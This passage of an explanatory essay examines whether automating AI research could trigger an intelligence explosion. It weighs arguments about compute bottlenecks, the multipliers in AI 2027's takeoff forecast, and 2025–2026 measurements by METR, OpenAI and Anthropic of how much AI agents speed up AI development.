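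The most serious difficulty is that companies may already have a sensible balance of chips and staff. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water as usual would not help much. The economists' formula has the same asymmetry. At ρ = −0.4, dividing labour by 162 makes progress 39 times slower, while multiplying it by 162 makes progress only 4.2 times faster. Someone who accepts that exponent can agree that SlowCorp would do very badly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

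Greenblatt doubts that today's balance between chips and researchers is special. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and both chips and researchers stayed valuable throughout. Greenblatt also imagines aliens who have the same chips as humans but think 50 times more slowly. They could conclude from their own companies that faster researchers would hardly help, but human companies show that they would be wrong. Greenblatt thinks we should not assume that we are in a better position than the aliens without specific evidence that the gains stop at human speed.

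Davidson answered a similar example by pointing out that human researchers ask for more computing power, which suggests that it already limits them. Aliens who could barely write enough code to keep their chips busy would have no reason to ask for more. But Davidson accepted that the aliens could probably use extra chips to search automatically through many designs, and thought the example was a strong argument against a hard limit.

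Readers of the post also objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for every researcher, and that some ordinary training runs take longer than the week it would have. One reader argued that SlowCorp would fail partly because today's methods do not suit such a company. If AI research had developed under those conditions, the reader said, researchers would have automated far more of their experiments and designed shorter training runs. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, and the reader could not guess how much less. This weakens the argument considerably, because the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on how badly SlowCorp does.

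Another reader expected a tenfold speed-up, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 ideas 50 times each. A reply noted that AutomatedCorp's workers would also be faster and more capable. Even with λ at 0.4, about the harshest value the reply's writer had seen, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed.

### Does progress depend on large experiments?

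In the formula with computing power as an input, a thousand small experiments can substitute for one large one. Some critics of Greenblatt's argument think progress is limited by the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. Suppose an experiment counts as near-frontier if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as training the company's largest model. A company with enough computing power for five such training runs could run 500 near-frontier experiments instead. If its total computing power and the amount used to train its largest model both grew tenfold, it could still run only 500.

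More efficient algorithms would not necessarily relieve the shortage of computing power either. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But if a company uses the same efficiency gain to build a more capable frontier model, the number of experiments it can run on models close to that frontier stays the same.

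Critics have good reason to care about scale, because methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. In the discussion of Greenblatt's argument, one reader asked whether researchers could have invented reasoning models by running huge numbers of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Such models may have been too weak for the experiments to reveal anything useful. But some important inventions have kept working as models have grown, including the transformer, the basic design of today's language models.

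Fast AI researchers could also choose to build smaller models. Greenblatt suggested that they might aim for a training run of about 10^25 calculations, a thousandth of what they could otherwise use, and estimated that this would set them back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research at the smaller scale went 20 times faster, the company could make up the loss in about two and a half months. It is an open question whether research would go that fast, but the example shows that companies have some choice in how large to make their frontier models.

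The historical record could help settle the dispute, but people interpret it differently. Davidson argues that the size of training runs has grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. A commenter replied that a single company can keep the number constant, because whether it spends $1 million or $100 million on a model, it can spend an additional 50% on 500 experiments at a thousandth of the scale.

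Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power by looking at the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. A company that can easily replace one with the other should have shifted strongly towards computing power, while a company that needs both should have kept the ratio between them more nearly constant.

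In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, computing power and labour were substitutes, which would let a large AI workforce keep making progress on a fixed supply of chips. When they adjusted for the growing size of the best models, labour and experiments were complements instead. The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones. The data also cover only four companies, and they had to estimate many of the figures.

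Even with plenty of chips, researchers may need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Davidson considers this a separate obstacle from the shortage of computing power and expects it to matter somewhat.

### How AI 2027 gets from 30 times the speed to 25 times the progress

AI 2027 forecasts takeoff through a series of increasingly capable systems. The first is a superhuman coder, which programs as well as a company's best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole of AI research, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at it. For each system, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each completing its tasks 30 times faster. The forecast's assumptions compare with Greenblatt's as follows:

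| | Speed relative to humans | Copies per human researcher | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 times, in programming | 30 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 30 times | 30 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 30 times | 30 | 250 |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 times | 50 | about 20 |

The superhuman coder speeds up programming about a hundredfold but AI research only fivefold, because programming is just one part of research. Much of the gain comes from using chips better. If a company today gave its best team all its chips instead of a fifth, the team might work only 1.5 times faster, since the chips would be idle or doing less useful work while people wrote the next experiment. With very fast programmers, the next experiment would be ready almost immediately, and the team might work nearly five times faster. The AI could also find bugs before experiments started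 and stop each one as soon as its result was clear.

AI 2027 estimates the effect of a superhuman AI researcher by first considering what would happen if a company's existing researchers worked 30 times faster. Each would have a thirtieth as much computing power per subjective hour. The forecast assumes, based on informal surveys, that a tenth of the usual computing power would cut a researcher's pace to 40%, and a thirtieth would cut it to about 22%. Progress would therefore be about seven times faster (30 × 0.22).

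The forecast then multiplies this by 3 for the additional copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. It roughly halves the result because copies of one AI might share the same blind spots, which leaves a multiplier of about 26. If the factors are independent, the multiplier would be less than 4 without the extra speed, about 9 without the extra copies, and about 10 without the gain in quality. Speed therefore contributes the most, even after the shortage of computing power removes more than three-quarters of its effect.

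The evidence behind these numbers is weak. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their normal pace with a tenth of their computing power. AI 2027 lowered this estimate to 40% because the researchers' work probably needed less computing power than research at leading companies. Extending the original 60% to a thirtieth of the computing power would make speed contribute about 14 instead of 7.

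A more direct survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, all working 30 times faster. They estimated that overall AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. AI 2027 doubled the average to get a figure for software alone, then multiplied it by 2.5 for the higher quality of the AI researchers, which again gave about 25. Both methods use the same adjustment for quality, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. A third method, which listed the ways AI could help and multiplied their effects, gave 417, but the forecasters rejected this as too high.

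Beyond a multiplier of 25, speed contributes much less. A superintelligent AI researcher has to meet the same speed and copy requirements as a superhuman one, so the tenfold increase in its multiplier comes from better research. The *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which the leading company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second at the start of 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Total token output rises less than fourfold, while the progress multiplier rises from 4 to 2,000.

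### When the loop speeds up and when it dies out

A high progress multiplier does not guarantee runaway progress. As with Yudkowsky's doublings of computing speed, the loop speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. AI 2027 describes this with r, the number of times AI researchers' work doubles in value each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose r is 2. To double the value of their work, the researchers must multiply their total effort so far by √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new effort as the one before, but only about 0.7 times as long. This matches AI 2027's typical forecast. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last, so the loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

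A shortage of computing power can keep the loop from accelerating even when r is 2. If doubling the value of labour makes progress only 1.41 times faster, as in the earlier formula at ρ = 0, the faster pace exactly offsets the added difficulty, and every doubling takes equally long. If ρ is negative, the pace eventually reaches its ceiling, and each doubling after that takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

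Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027's takeoff forecast, later helped develop a more detailed model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It first estimates when AI will automate programming, then when AI will match the best researchers, and finally how quickly AI will improve itself. Unlike the earlier model of when AI would automate programming, it includes the computing power needed for experiments. As programming becomes faster, experiments increasingly limit progress, so further gains in programming matter less.

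The final stage therefore depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. An AI with better taste learns more from the same chips. Taste alone can sustain the loop only if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's typical assumptions it does not, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took three months, ten would take about six and a half years, compared with about ten months at AI 2027's typical rate. But the uncertainty is large. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027.

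Takeoff can still be fast when taste alone is not enough, because the model also includes a growing supply of chips and some benefit from better programming. In Lifland's version of the model, AI goes from automating all of a company's programming to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations, and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because AI might also speed up the design and production of chips.

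The forecasts changed again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median date for automating all of a leading company's programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. Their estimates of when takeoff would begin changed much more than their estimates of how long it would last. Later that year, they also began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecasts.

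Forethought's work puts more weight on the number of AI workers. According to the AI Futures Project, a report by Davidson and Tom Houlden converts improvements in AI into an equivalent increase in parallel workers. This makes different improvements easy to compare, but it makes the forecast depend on how well a huge workforce can divide up research. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year, software improvements alone could match the effect of at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power. That estimate already accounts for a possible shortage of chips for experiments.

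The loop can weaken in other places too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a company might run short of computing power for training better models or running its AI researchers, as well as for experiments. People can also hold up research if AI can do only some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI labour cheaper from extending it to more tasks. By Amdahl's law, the share of work still left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. Halving that share doubles the limit, but making the AI faster doesn't change it.

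Large gains might not require an especially fast feedback loop. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, presents a model with 8 adjustable numbers in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's model leaves out full automation of programming and superhuman research taste, and assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Its median forecast is still that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

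## Has faster AI work sped up research so far?

Researchers at the leading AI companies already hand much of their daily work to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. The companies and outside evaluators have published several measurements of the effect. Some cover how long tasks take, others how much each researcher produces, and only a few how quickly AI itself improves.

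### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week programming, and AI makes the programming eight times as fast. The same work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher can do about 1.8 times as much in a week. If every researcher gained equally while the company's chips stayed the same, software would progress about 1.3 times as fast under the economists' formula with ρ = 0. If better algorithms account for half of all AI progress, AI as a whole would improve only about 1.2 times as fast.

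| | Gain in this example |
|---|---|
| Speed of a programming task | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 1.8 times |
| Software progress | 1.3 times |
| AI progress, including better chips | 1.2 times |

Output can also rise even when no task gets faster. Someone who supervises four agents may finish more in a week even if each agent takes as long on its task as a person would.

### Developers who only felt faster

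In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects the time a task takes. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on established open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they usually used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

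Those models are long out of date, and METR began a second trial later that year. It did not produce reliable results, partly because many developers would no longer work without AI (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). In its February update, METR (2026) adds that it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It also could not measure time properly when developers ran several agents at once. If one person supervises two agents that each work for an hour, each task takes an hour, but the person finishes two tasks in that hour.

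The 18% speed-up that some people have quoted from the second trial is a raw figure for developers who returned from the first one, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers kept many such tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, the overall estimate is too low. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

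Surveys give higher numbers. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value if people use the time they save on less important tasks. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. March 2025 falls during the trial in which developers thought they were faster but were actually slower, so the survey estimates may well be too high.

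### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in two instalments, in September and November. In the second, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, sorting the tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
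|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents may have improved less than these numbers suggest, because the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give them.

An agent's success rate also doesn't directly measure how much time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task without it. At a 23% success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time on average, which hardly justifies using the agent. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times faster.

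The gains vary widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Under the same assumptions, a three-hour monitoring task would go 2.7 times faster and a three-hour serving task only 1.1 times faster. By Amdahl's law, serving tasks would soon take up most of the remaining time.

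Figures for agent use are much more dramatic. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, and by October they averaged 5.7 per researcher. Over the same period, the median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from over $600 to $2,400. That fits the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. All of these figures measure inputs to research, which a company can increase by running more agents on work that produces nothing useful.

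One of OpenAI's surveys comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth. It asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months with the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would each have to do 1.67 times as much to make up for the loss. But if large teams duplicate some of their work, losing people reduces output by less. If output is proportional to team size raised to the power λ, with λ between 0.3 and 0.7, the agents would be worth the same as making everyone 1.2 to 1.4 times faster. These estimates all rest on answers to a hypothetical question.

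### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work. The company reported an eightfold rise in code output by the second quarter of 2026. In July, METR (2026) published Thomas Kwa's estimate of what this increase implies for research.

If each project needed a fixed mix of programming and other work, and programming used to take half the time, then even instant programming could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code output means that researchers now write much more code for each hour of other work, presumably because the code is useful. Under one standard economic formula, output per researcher rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa found that other formulas also gave more than a doubling.

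The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Agents can write long-winded code, and people may ask for programs they would not have thought worth writing before. One reader described using AI to test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work is led by AI, where Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by human working time. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure the speed-up, which also depends on how much time people spend supervising and whether they had been short of time for those tasks.

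### Choosing what to work on

An agent that runs experiments quickly can also waste chip time quickly if its research taste is poor. In interviews for the November report, which The Rundown AI summarises, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

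Planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work in OpenAI's September figures. In the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

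METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain this difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

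*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If progress sped up to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it roughly 1.6 times faster. If progress sped up to only 1.4 times the old rate, the same calculation implies that AI made it roughly 1.3 times faster.

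A multiplier of 1.6 is higher than the 1.2 that an eightfold gain in programming produced in the earlier example. Perhaps AI helps with much more than programming, or researchers are less short of chips than the formula assumes, or METR's estimate is too high. A multiplier of 1.6 is still well below the fivefold gain that *AI 2027* forecasts from a superhuman coder, but it surprised some experts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

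The evidence has two serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to practise. The index's scale matters too, as it did for chess ratings, because models can gain points twice as fast without becoming useful twice as fast.

Test scores have also accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so it mostly excludes that jump, but another new method could have a similar effect. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

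*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause, so the difference between 1.9 and 2 has practical consequences. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just under 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to establish whether it has.

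### Which figures could show a rising multiplier?

Most of the published figures can rise for reasons other than faster progress:

| Published figure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|
| Hours that agents work, or spending on them | More copies, including copies doing useless work |
| Lines of code | Longer or less valuable code |
| Success on delegated tasks | Better choice of what to delegate |
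| Experiments per researcher | More chips |
| Researchers' own estimates | Optimism |
| Scores on a capability index | More training compute, new methods, tuning to the tests |

The capability index is the most useful of these because it measures results and because an analyst can allow for some of the other causes, but only if they know how much computing power went into each model and how many people worked on it. Looking only at released models can be misleading. Mowshowitz notes that they could show a single jump and otherwise no change in pace, whereas Anthropic's internal models continued the faster trend.

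The number of experiments per researcher is hard to interpret even when chips are plentiful. OpenAI reported a record in August, but its computing power had also grown. That month, new security rules cut the chips assigned to one class of models by 59%, and within a week other work was using about 85% of the freed chips. OpenAI's researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, as people who expect a shortage of computing power would predict.

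Experts may interpret the same figures differently. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), warned that new data might not resolve the participants' disagreements because they started from different assumptions. For example, rapid automation of programming is consistent with both a coming explosion in AI progress and a coming bottleneck.

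The two sides should expect the index to behave differently from here. OpenAI's September report predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies open-ended research as one such task, though it allows that progress may not depend on it. If that view is right, agents will keep completing more of the tasks people give them, but the index will stop accelerating. If the acceleration instead compounds, Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over that period. If the index keeps accelerating while researchers still find the agents' judgement poor, then judgement is a much weaker bottleneck than the sceptics expect.
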